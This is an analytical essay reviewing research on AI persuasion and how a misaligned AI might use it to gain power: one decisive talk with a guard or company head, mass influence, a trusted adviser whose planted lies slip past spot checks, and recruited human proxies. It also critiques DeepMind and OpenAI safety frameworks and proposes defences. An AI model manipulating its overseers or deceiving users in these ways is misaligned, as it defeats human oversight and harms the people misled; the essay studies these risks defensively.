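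So far, language models have gained little from personal data, though they might do better than the theories, since they have read so much about people. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 political and demographic details about its readers. Its targeted messages moved opinions by 4.83 points and its best untargeted ones by 6.20, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for targeted messages over a single generic one. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization, including training a model on personal data and choosing replies to suit the individual, and none added more than one point.

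Some results are more favourable to tailoring. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) estimates that matching an advertisement's style to each reader's personality would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the benefit of such matching. But the estimate of 2,490 is based on people's ratings of how persuasive the advertisements were, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) warns that such ratings rarely match messages' actual effects.

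In a 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents. Dalmiere and colleagues, who call personalisation decisive, cite a success rate of 64.4% and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion from this experiment. These appear to be the same result, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are 81% higher than even odds. The experiment compared GPT-4 with humans who had no personal information, so the result combines the effect of the information with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

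In the two studies of donation appeals in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), messages personalised for the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised messages beat generic ones in only one of the studies. A system that is unsure who it is talking to may therefore do better with a generic message.

These experiments may understate what a well-informed system could do. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most studies tell the model only a person's opinion or demographic details. A good human persuader learns more by asking questions. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, tested whether OpenAI's o3 could do this. The persuader had to get a target to choose a given policy out of three by revealing facts about the policies. Revealing two particular facts would win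 the target over, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose a different policy.

When the target was a perfectly rational program, o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance if it had to find out by asking. Humans did moderately well either way. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, clearly so when it could see what the targets knew and valued. It evidently didn't need to find out what people knew and valued to persuade them. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer systems may well be better at asking.

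The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers support the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. The best human moved opinions by 9.9 points and the AI by 13.9. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, and clearly ahead in 45 of the 49 overlapping groups of targets examined. It used one approach, supplying information, so it beat all these humans at one task without choosing a different method for each target.

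One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues suggest is a cruder form of the combination argument. Someone who hears more claims is more likely to hear one that suits them, so a persuader who can make enough arguments has less need to know which one will work. If each claim had an independent 3% chance of suiting the listener, the constrained AI's 12 claims would include a suitable one 31% of the time, and the unconstrained AI's 37 would include one 68% of the time.

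### Whether an approach still works when an AI uses it

Arguments seem to stay persuasive when people know an AI is making them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one identifying it as an AI. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it. Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference in persuasiveness between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human, immediately or five weeks later. But telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive. A system that imitated a disinterested friend would therefore lose some of its influence if people learned that it was trying to persuade them.

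Other methods that work for humans may not work as well for an AI. Deep canvassing has durably changed minds in doorstep conversations, but in the *Levers* experiments, models told to use it did worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to present policies in terms of the listener's own values also did worse. The medium may be partly responsible, because human persuaders in the 2026 experiments who relied on stories, values or listening did no better in typed conversations than those who relied on facts. A convincing manner may not be enough either. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), varying a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave.

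Part of some people's influence comes from who they are and what they risk. The Black musician Daryl Davis persuaded members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it by befriending them. An AI could copy every sentence Davis said, but much of his influence came from being a man they were supposed to despise who sat down with them at some risk to himself. A system with nothing to lose also can't offer the evidence that a general gives by sharing the soldiers' danger, or a doctor gives by taking the medicine first.

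*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) found that video had only a small advantage, which suggests that physical presence by itself adds little. But a stranger on video has little of the influence of a friend or family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the target already knows and trusts. An AI can earn some trust by being right repeatedly, and it could recruit a charismatic human to supply the rest. It would then be relying on that person's standing as well as its own ability.

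### Persuasion as market-making

A 2026 essay on LessWrong describes a way to out-persuade humans without imitation or charm. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, and this is easiest when it is true. But any two people can make only so many deals that benefit them both. A persuader who knows many people can find more deals, because even if I have nothing you want, I may know someone who does.

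The essay compares this to market-making in finance. A market maker buys shares from people who want to sell now and sells them later at a slightly higher price. The sellers and buyers get to trade when they like, and the market maker keeps the difference. Similarly, a persuader at the centre of a network can arrange deals that leave everyone better off and take part of the benefit as influence.

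The main example is Lyndon Johnson, later US president, as described in Robert Caro's biography *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became the Democratic leader in the Senate, the position had little formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their Senate seats. Committee places were assigned largely by seniority, so many senators preferred a place that someone else held. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. The senators got committees they wanted, but they knew Johnson had arranged it and might not help them again if they displeased him. He also brokered votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators who disliked and distrusted him still made these deals.

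An AI could do this with far more people. With ten times as many people, there are about a hundred times as many pairs who might trade. Most pairs will have nothing to exchange, but the number of possible deals still grows much faster than the number of people. The essay argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be superhumanly persuasive because it could find better deals, and that it could use its share of the gains to get more information and access.

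Only part of this is persuasion through talk. Telling a senator that a colleague would gladly swap places is persuasion, but arranging the swap is trade, and hinting that the favours may stop is a threat. The same words would have achieved little if Johnson had been unable to deliver what he offered. One reader of the essay asked whether Johnson was a powerful persuader or just powerful once he led the Senate. The author replied that the power came from the trades, since the position had given Johnson's predecessors so little of it. That is a good explanation of how Johnson started, but every successful deal gave him more to offer or withhold, so his later successes are weaker evidence of his skill with words.

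Unlike eloquence, market-making therefore depends on how many people the system knows about, how accurately it knows what they want, and whether they trust it to deliver. Greater general capability should help the system find deals. But two equally capable systems with different networks could each do better with their own contacts, so this route doesn't produce a single scale either.

Persuasion through trade also has a limit. Once no senator can gain from another swap, Johnson has nothing left to offer. The same reader objected that public health campaigns often fail even though their advice is true and in people's interests. The author replied that many people prefer comfort now to better health in thirty years, and that true information can't make a bad deal attractive. If so, a market maker can't persuade a guard to open a prison gate unless someone can offer the guard something worth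 more than keeping it shut. The argument supports the weak conclusion, if it is widened to include trade, but not the strong conclusion that an AI could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything.

Deals that make sense individually can add up to a bad result. Suppose a thousand people can each gain £100 from a deal with an AI, and each deal adds to the AI's power in a way that costs every one of them 20p. Each person is better off accepting, whatever the others do, but if everyone accepts, each gains £100 and loses £200. Anyone who refused alone would give up the £100 and barely slow the AI down. Competing AIs might offer people better terms, but according to the essay, small advantages could compound until one system dominated.

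### More conversations instead of better ones

An AI no more persuasive than a human could still have far more influence by talking to more people. Canvassers in the 2026 experiments moved opinions by 6.9 points. If each point means one more person in a hundred who agrees, a canvasser would win over about 690 people in a career of 10,000 conversations, and an equally persuasive AI that held ten million conversations would win over about 690,000. A human who moved opinions by 50 points in every conversation would win over only 5,000 people over 10,000 conversations. Holding more conversations doesn't make any of them more persuasive, so it supports neither the weak conclusion nor the strong one, but it may matter more than either.

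But people have to agree to talk. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to half of all American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Each conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people, and only about five cents of that paid for running the model.

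Chen and colleagues estimate that AI persuades a voter for $48–74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but this comparison depends heavily on one assumption. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per vote. For a campaign that has to recruit its own listeners, conversations with an AI may therefore be an expensive way to win votes.

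A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have this problem. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If a chatbot moved 100 million users by an average of a tenth of a point, about 100,000 people would change sides. That average is less than a hundredth of the 13.9 points in the 2026 experiments, and too small for anyone to notice in a single conversation. The effect of one conversation mostly fades within months, so the lasting effect also depends largely on whether repeated conversations renew it or build on it. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

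Holding many conversations could also make each one more persuasive, by showing which approach works best on whom. A company comparing 20 approaches across 16 groups of people, with 1,300 people for each combination to detect differences of about five percentage points, would need 416,000 conversations. That is a tiny fraction of what a popular chatbot holds in a week. The company would also need to know the effect of each conversation. David Rand, who worked with Tappin on the microtargeting study, points out that a company selling goods can see who bought them, whereas reliable data on voters' attitudes and choices is much harder to get. Chatbots are therefore likely to learn what persuades each customer well before they learn what persuades each voter.

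## What the answer changes in models of catastrophic risk

Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe involve persuasion. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might talk people into giving it power that they can't take back. People might also use persuasive AI against one another and end up with a war or a permanent dictatorship. At least four routes could lead there:

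| Route | Needs a single scale? | Needs a high ceiling? | Is an advantage with some targets enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive conversation with a key person | No | Yes, for that person and that request | Only if the key person is one of them |
| Influence on millions of people | No | No | Yes, if there are enough of them |
| A trusted adviser whose errors go unnoticed | No | No, since trust does most of the work | Yes, if they make important decisions |
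| Human recruits who seek power for the AI | No | Only for the recruits | Yes |

None of the routes to catastrophe requires persuasive ability to form a single scale. A catastrophe depends on what particular people do, whether or not the system that persuaded them could also have persuaded everyone else. A single scale would matter mainly for predicting the danger from tests on other people.

### One decisive conversation

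The key person might be a guard, a general or the head of an AI company. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes doubts that a short conversation would be enough to persuade such a person. For evolutionary reasons, Barnes expects that an untrusted stranger has few easy ways to change what someone does about anything important. Deliberate attempts to find such ways have also achieved little. Barnes gives the example of MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, but has the impression that the CIA didn't run it very well.

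Barnes defines "highly competent persuasion" as an AI's ability to get a person, half the time, to trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. The person knows that the AI may be lying and can fake realistic videos, and talks to it for as long as they like. Barnes gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of extra development could produce such a system at least a year before AI can make long-term strategic plans, but called this and similar estimates "very made-up".

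Such a system would be an extraordinary persuader, but it would fail with half its targets, and someone who trusts a source may still refuse to open a prison gate. But Barnes points out that the AI wouldn't have to convince anyone permanently. It would only need enough trust for the person to come back before the effect wore off. It would then be acting as an adviser, and the first conversation would matter mainly because it led to others.

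One essay on LessWrong suggests that a persuasive AI would first target the heads of AI companies. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and to be fond of what they have built, and control of one such company would give an AI access to hundreds of millions of users and to the software that the company's models write for others. If this is right, the limit on what persuasion can achieve is highest for some of the people with the most power to give away. But someone who is fond of a system may still refuse a request with terrible consequences, and company heads also have boards, colleagues and security staff who may object.

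This route becomes easier if several people could each do what the AI wants, so a low limit on its chance of persuading any one of them is much less reassuring. If any of 100 guards could open the gate, and the AI has an independent 1% chance of persuading each one, it has about a 63% chance of persuading at least one.

### Mass influence

Of the risks from persuasion, mass influence requires the smallest effect per conversation. A system that moves a hundred million people by a fraction of a point can change a close election, even if it persuades each of them far less than it could. Average persuasiveness is a sensible measure of this risk because the effects on individuals add up, as long as the average covers the people the system reaches.

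The catastrophes on this route would develop slowly. In Barnes's account, ideologies compete for followers, and the most aggressive ones are held back because believers pass on their ideas imperfectly and their children drift away. Persuasive AI could help each ideology keep its members and teach its views more faithfully. People would then have more reason to shield their children from rival systems. In Barnes's worst cases, the result is stable authoritarian rule, or groups so isolated that they can't cooperate against a common threat.

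An older forum post about persuasion tools makes a similar argument and adds that the tools needn't be very good. Its author thinks it would matter a lot if one group's ideas spread 10% faster. If each follower of an idea produces 1.1 followers in each round of spreading, the idea will have 6.7 times as many followers after 20 rounds, while a rival that only replaces its followers will not have grown. Real ideas run out of new people to reach, and rivals copy tools that work, so the author expects gradual change and better defences. But even a modest decline in public reasoning could leave a society worse at noticing other dangers, including misaligned AI.

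Neither author considers persuasion the main threat from AI. The forum post gives a 5% chance that it is more important than the alignment problem. Barnes rates the threat from persuasion as perhaps a tenth as large as that from ordinary alignment failures, but suggests that about a quarter of those failures would involve persuasion across a whole society.

### The trusted adviser

An AI doesn't need to be eloquent to mislead the politician who believes it about a disloyal aide because it has often been right. Barnes described this mechanism in 2021. Someone uses an assistant that is reliable on questions they can check, such as local news or which product to buy. They come to trust it on questions they can't check, and let it summarise and filter what they read. Barnes gave a 30% chance that this would be possible in time to matter, twice the figure for persuasion by a suspicious-looking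 stranger.

The user in this story assumes that reliability forms a single scale, like a chess rating, and therefore that an adviser who is good on one subject will be good on others. If an AI's abilities and motives vary from subject to subject, this assumption makes the error dangerous.

AI can also mislead people without anyone intending it. British police supported a ban on visiting Israeli football fans with evidence that included a match an AI had made up. Barnes expects companies to train assistants on users' approval, which would teach them to give strong arguments for what a user already thinks and weak ones for the other side.

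A deliberate lie would be hard to find among thousands of accurate statements. If a politician's staff check 2% of the AI's claims at random, they will miss any given lie 98% of the time, and the AI could tell 34 lies before the staff had an even chance of catching one. Checking the most important claims first would improve the odds a lot, but only if the staff can tell which claims are important and can check them against a source that doesn't depend on the same AI.

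One critic of the politician scenario compares the AI to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field or let politics influence their advice. The critic argues that this bias causes problems but hasn't destroyed any democracies. The scenario's author replies that a human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking and hear from people who disagree. An AI could advise thousands of decision-makers at once and also choose which disagreements they hear about. The critic accepts that decision-makers would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for the problem.

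The critic is right about the name, which affects what researchers should measure. A test of how far a model moves strangers' opinions in ten minutes provides little evidence about this route. Researchers would learn more by planting errors in an assistant's work and counting how many its regular users notice after a month of good advice.

### Human proxies

An AI that wants power could help ambitious people get it and then act through them. The LessWrong essay that discusses company heads suggests that the AI could back many such people and concentrate on those who make progress. It argues that this must be possible because humans have taken over countries before. A friend of its author objected that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which other people are already competing for every opening. The friend added that society reacts to strange new tactics, whereas a computer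 can be secure one minute and hacked the next.

This route suits a persuader with very uneven abilities, because the AI chooses its targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 would take instructions from a chatbot, and one in 1,000 of those has the money, official position or technical skill to be useful. A chatbot with 100 million users could then find ten useful recruits, even though it would fail with 99.99% of the people it talked to and its average persuasiveness would look negligible.

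However, the useful people may be harder to recruit than everyone else. One reader of the essay imagines a likeable, not especially clever AI that brings together five people with different skills, who trust one another because they all trust the AI. The same reader notes that people who become attached to chatbots are seldom the security experts and engineers such a team would want. Barnes's second kind of persuader, to which Barnes gave another 30%, might do better. It is a companion that influences its user about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does.

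Recruits also have to win power from people who never agreed to talk to the AI. Backing many recruits helps less than the calculation for the guards suggests, because only one can hold each office and exposing one would make the public suspicious of the others. The market for power should work best when recruits still have to win office, but it works less well if the recruit already holds it.

### Three officials

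The invented persuaders A, B and C show how much depends on the number of people who must agree. A succeeds with 60%, 20% and 10% of the three audiences, B with 20%, 50% and 15%, and C with 10%, 25% and 40%. Imagine that an AI wants something from three officials, one from each audience. For A, the chance of winning over at least one is

1 − (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 71.2%

and the chance of winning over all three is

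0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2%

The table adds the other two persuaders, a system that picks the best of the three approaches for each official, and an even persuader who succeeds with 30% of every audience:

| Persuader | Average | At least one official | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.0% | 71.2% | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| B | 28.3% | 66.0% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| C | 25.0% | 59.5% | 14.5% | 1.0% |
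| Even persuader | 30.0% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Best approach for each | 50.0% | 88.0% | 50.0% | 12.0% |

A has a higher average success rate than B but is less likely to persuade all three officials. The even persuader has the same average as A but is more than twice as likely to persuade all three, and less likely to persuade at least one. In general, for a given average, uneven success rates help when the persuader needs only one person to agree and hurt when everyone must agree.

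Choosing the best approach for each official raises the chance of persuading at least one by about a quarter, from 71% to 88%, and the chance of persuading all three tenfold, from 1.2% to 12%. So a specialist is already dangerous where one person can act alone, and a system that combines persuaders increases the danger most where several people have to agree.

These figures assume that the officials decide independently, but officials who read the same news or trust one another's judgement won't. If their answers are as strongly correlated as these success rates allow, A persuades all three 10% of the time and the combined system 40%, while each persuades at least one only 60% of the time. An AI that advises all three could create this kind of dependence. Requiring three signatures would then give little more protection than requiring only the most sceptical official's.

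Dependence can also protect people. Suppose the AI has to approach the officials one at a time, starting with the easiest, and any official who refuses reports the attempt and ends it. The combined system then fails completely if the first official refuses, so its chance of at least one success falls from 88% to 60%.

### What a threshold for manipulation can mean

Some developers add extra safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in its interactions with people, and if severe additional harm, compared with a world without generative AI, could reasonably follow. The company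 calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

This wording fits the evidence that ability varies between subjects, which is King's reason for testing in specific settings. But it doesn't specify whether a model has to reach the level in one context or in several. If the contexts were the three audiences and the threshold were a 50% success rate, A would reach it with the first audience and B with the second, but neither would reach it on average. The combined system would reach it on average, but not with the third audience.

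The result therefore depends heavily on which contexts the developer tests. A developer that didn't test the one context where its model excels could honestly report that the model was below the threshold. Outsiders currently have little say in the choice of contexts. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, describes the update as an overall improvement but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

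The framework also treats manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use the model. It therefore requires safeguards such as user verification and account monitoring only when the company releases a model to outsiders. That makes sense if the danger is a propagandist with an account, but not if a misaligned model might manipulate the company's own managers before its release. The framework covers misalignment separately, through levels for stealth and for the ability to do AI research, but a model could be mediocre at both and still be a very persuasive adviser.

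Google DeepMind recommends only moderate protection against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because it thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. This argument is good for mass influence but poor for a single conversation with someone who can act the same day.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about fifteen pages on manipulation, including separate threat models and tests by outsiders. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's list of thresholds that it couldn't rule out the model approaching, which includes cyberattacks, biological information and stealth, but not manipulation. Hackenburg and colleagues had by then shown AI beating professional persuaders. The two findings are compatible because a system can raise more for charity than any canvasser without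 being able to cause severe harm.

### OpenAI's rules on use

OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind too. The first version of its safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each graded from low to critical. A single grade can hide differences between the findings it covers. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o as its main example, because the assessment put findings that differed between formats under one "medium" label.

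The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracked three other areas. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, and it was no longer even on the list of risks for further research.

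The absence of a single scale gives OpenAI's approach some support. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, rules out their use for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. A company can enforce that rule without knowing how its model ranks as a persuader, but it has to detect the manipulation, and the adviser route works because nobody notices anything wrong. OpenAI also describes the document as partly a target that its models don't yet fully meet. Despite its problems, a capability test can give a warning before anyone has used the model to do harm.

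Other developers and regulators still treat manipulation as a severe risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks that signatories must examine. They too have to decide which contexts to test and how many successes count.

### Tests and forecasts without a scale

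Because persuasive ability has no single scale, a system that wins one kind of argument may be ordinary at the next. That could be reassuring, but it could also make the danger harder to see. A model could become very good at persuading lonely people, investors, or its own developers while its general scores hardly moved. If its success rate rises from 10% to 40% in one domain out of ten and stays the same in the others, its average rises by only three percentage points.

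Targeted post-training can make a small model as persuasive as a much larger one, so someone could build a dangerously persuasive specialist from a model that raises no concern on any test of general capability. The Go program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is an extreme example of such narrow specialization.

Broad tests are still useful if persuasive ability is only partially ordered. Skills in different domains probably share some causes, so a model that has improved in every tested domain deserves a closer look in the untested ones. But broad tests can't assure safety. If a model is dangerous in one of 20 domains and testers pick five at random, they will miss that domain three times out of four.

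Testing all 20 domains also makes a false alarm likely. If each test has a 5% chance of one, a harmless model will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Developers would need to repeat any test that raised an alarm, using new participants, and decide in advance what they would do if the result was confirmed. It makes sense to begin with the domains where one success could do the most damage, even if the model seems unlikely to do well in them.

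Tests should also record whether a model tries to persuade at all. FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models nearly always tried when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory, but tried less often when it was plainly harmful. A model's willingness to persuade can therefore vary by topic as much as its skill does, and developers can change that willingness with further training.

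Forecasts have the same weakness as general scores. Altman's forecast treats "superhuman persuasion" as a single milestone, but AI could become superhuman at different kinds of persuasion at very different times. Barnes's separate definitions are more useful because each describes something an observer could check. A similar forecast for the adviser route could predict the share of legislators whose briefings all pass through one company's models, and one for the proxy route could predict how many people will have broken the law at a chatbot's suggestion. Either number could rise alarmingly even if models got no better at changing opinions in experiments.

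### Defences

The obvious protection against a decisive conversation is to require several people to agree. With the invented figures, A would win over all three officials 21.6% of the time if they all came from the first audience, compared with 1.2% for the mixed group. No audience is hardest for every persuader, since the third resists A best but C does well with it. An organisation that doesn't know which persuader it faces should therefore choose reviewers who respond to different things.

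That advice works less well against a system that adapts to each reviewer. The combined persuader wins over a mixed group 12% of the time, but it would win over all three officials from the third audience only 6.4% of the time. Choosing the people who are hardest to persuade by any method works better against such a system. In either case, the reviewers need to be actually separate, with their own sources and preferably advice from different AI systems.

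Rival AI systems could expose one another's lies, but we probably can't count on it, according to the source of the politician scenario. They might collude, or might never see each other's work. A politician who watched two trusted systems accuse each other might just pick one, and officials who stopped trusting AI altogether would fall behind those who didn't. An organisation could reduce these problems by giving the second system the original documents instead of the first system's summary, and by paying staff to investigate disagreements.

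Limits on exposure suit some routes better than others. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, so a guard who can receive only a few short messages is safer than one who chats with it at length. Ending conversations early also keeps a stranger from becoming a trusted adviser. But an office that uses an assistant for all its work can't ration it without losing most of the benefit. Limits on what the assistant may decide or filter would be more practical there.

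To reduce the risk from mass influence, Barnes suggests training models to be truthful instead of loyal to a set of values, avoiding crude user approval as a training signal, and building systems that help people filter out manipulative content. Barnes notes that the last of these could go wrong if a company under pressure to stop misinformation trained its system to post corrections and rewarded it whenever readers came to agree with the experts. This would train the system to persuade, and readers would be no better protected if the experts were mistaken.
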